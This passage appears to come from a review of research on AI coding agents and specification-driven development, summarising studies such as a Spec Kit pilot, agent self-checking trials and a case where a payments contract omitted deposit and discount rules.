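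Reusable components showed no such decline among the 13 models that Jin and colleagues tested. LEGO added 0.195 to GPT-5.6 Terra's score and 0.124 to that of the weakest model, Nemotron Super 3. The comparison included Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The trials of TraceDev and the two planning methods used older or smaller models. These methods may help little with mid-sized programs that current models already complete alone, and more with very large ones, but those trials did not test this.

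### Letting a reviewed specification govern the work

In *specification-driven development*, developers direct a coding agent with a written specification instead of a series of chat messages. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes three degrees of control. Developers may write a specification only to guide the first version, keep it up to date alongside the code, or edit only the specification and generate the code from it. The paper also notes a lack of benchmarks for checking whether these methods satisfy requirements and maintain traceability.

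Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, studied 14 experienced engineers on three web projects at one company. For two months, they used AI tools with ordinary written tickets. For the next two months, they used Spec Kit, an open-source set of tools from GitHub, for larger changes. Each team wrote fixed rules for its project. For each larger change, the engineers wrote a specification, turned it into a technical plan, and divided the plan into tasks for the agent.

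| Measure | Before | With Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to deliver a feature | 8–12 working days | 6–9 working days |
| Late emergency fixes per sprint | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Releases withdrawn per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Changed lines reverted within two weeks | 12–18% | 6–10% |
| Time to write the specification and plan for a medium feature | No formal specification | 45–90 minutes |

Farrag's study had no control group, its figures are approximate, and newer models may have come out during it. Farrag did not count missing requirements, so the results do not show whether the specifications prevented any. Teams did have fewer mismatches between web pages and the services behind them after writing down the interfaces.

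Farrag concludes that specification discipline, "not model capability", limits the dependability of AI-assisted software. The pilot cannot support this conclusion because it did not compare models. In E2E-SWE, some models completed several times as many programs as others from the same specifications, so the model can make a large difference.

Adding automatic checks to this process had a small effect in the one controlled comparison. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, had agents add 32 features to five existing projects, in 128 runs. In some runs, the agents checked each stage of their work against the project's code. A language model rated the results of these runs 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale than the results of the others. The agents in the other runs also followed a specification, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the specification itself.

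Repeated audits can also find many faults. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project in which an agent refined its specification 14 times and then checked the code against the final version 17 times. These 31 audits led to 201 corrections before a person ran the program. Without a comparison project, it is unclear how many of those faults ordinary testing would have found.

### When the specification omits a business rule

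In *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) describe a system that their company, HireNimbus, used to build software for small service businesses. An agent turns each request into a detailed contract, then revises it to remove unsupported requirements and unclear wording. One agent writes code from the contract, and another writes tests from it without seeing the code.

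If a test fails, the system classifies the cause as a bug, a gap in the contract, an ambiguous contract or a problem unrelated to the requirement. Each cause leads to a different correction. An ambiguous contract, for example, needs clearer wording before the agent tries again.

Over three to four weeks, the company used the system for 17 features and caught five bugs or gaps before merging the code. The report does not compare the system with a simpler one. People still had to fix some websites and technical problems.

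The code for customer payments passed its automatic tests after two rounds, but two errors appeared later. The final charge ignored deposits that customers had paid outside the online payment service, and it applied discounts incorrectly. For a $1,000 job with a $200 cash deposit, for example, the program could charge the full $1,000. The contract left out the rules for these deposits and discounts, so the tests did not check them. Because no test failed, the system had no failure to classify as a gap in the contract.

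These were validation failures, because the program met its written contract but not the business's needs. Better traceability would not have found them, because a graph like TraceDev's starts with the written requirements and could have shown every link in the payments program as complete.

A checker can sometimes notice gaps in a specification. In the trial by Sion and April, the two-stage checker asked in all five runs whether the documents service should accept an empty payment identifier, which the builder never asked. But no agent in any version of the trial asked whether administrators should be able to read every user's documents. In SWE-Clar, asking the client questions helped agents recover many unstated requirements, but the client already knew the answers.
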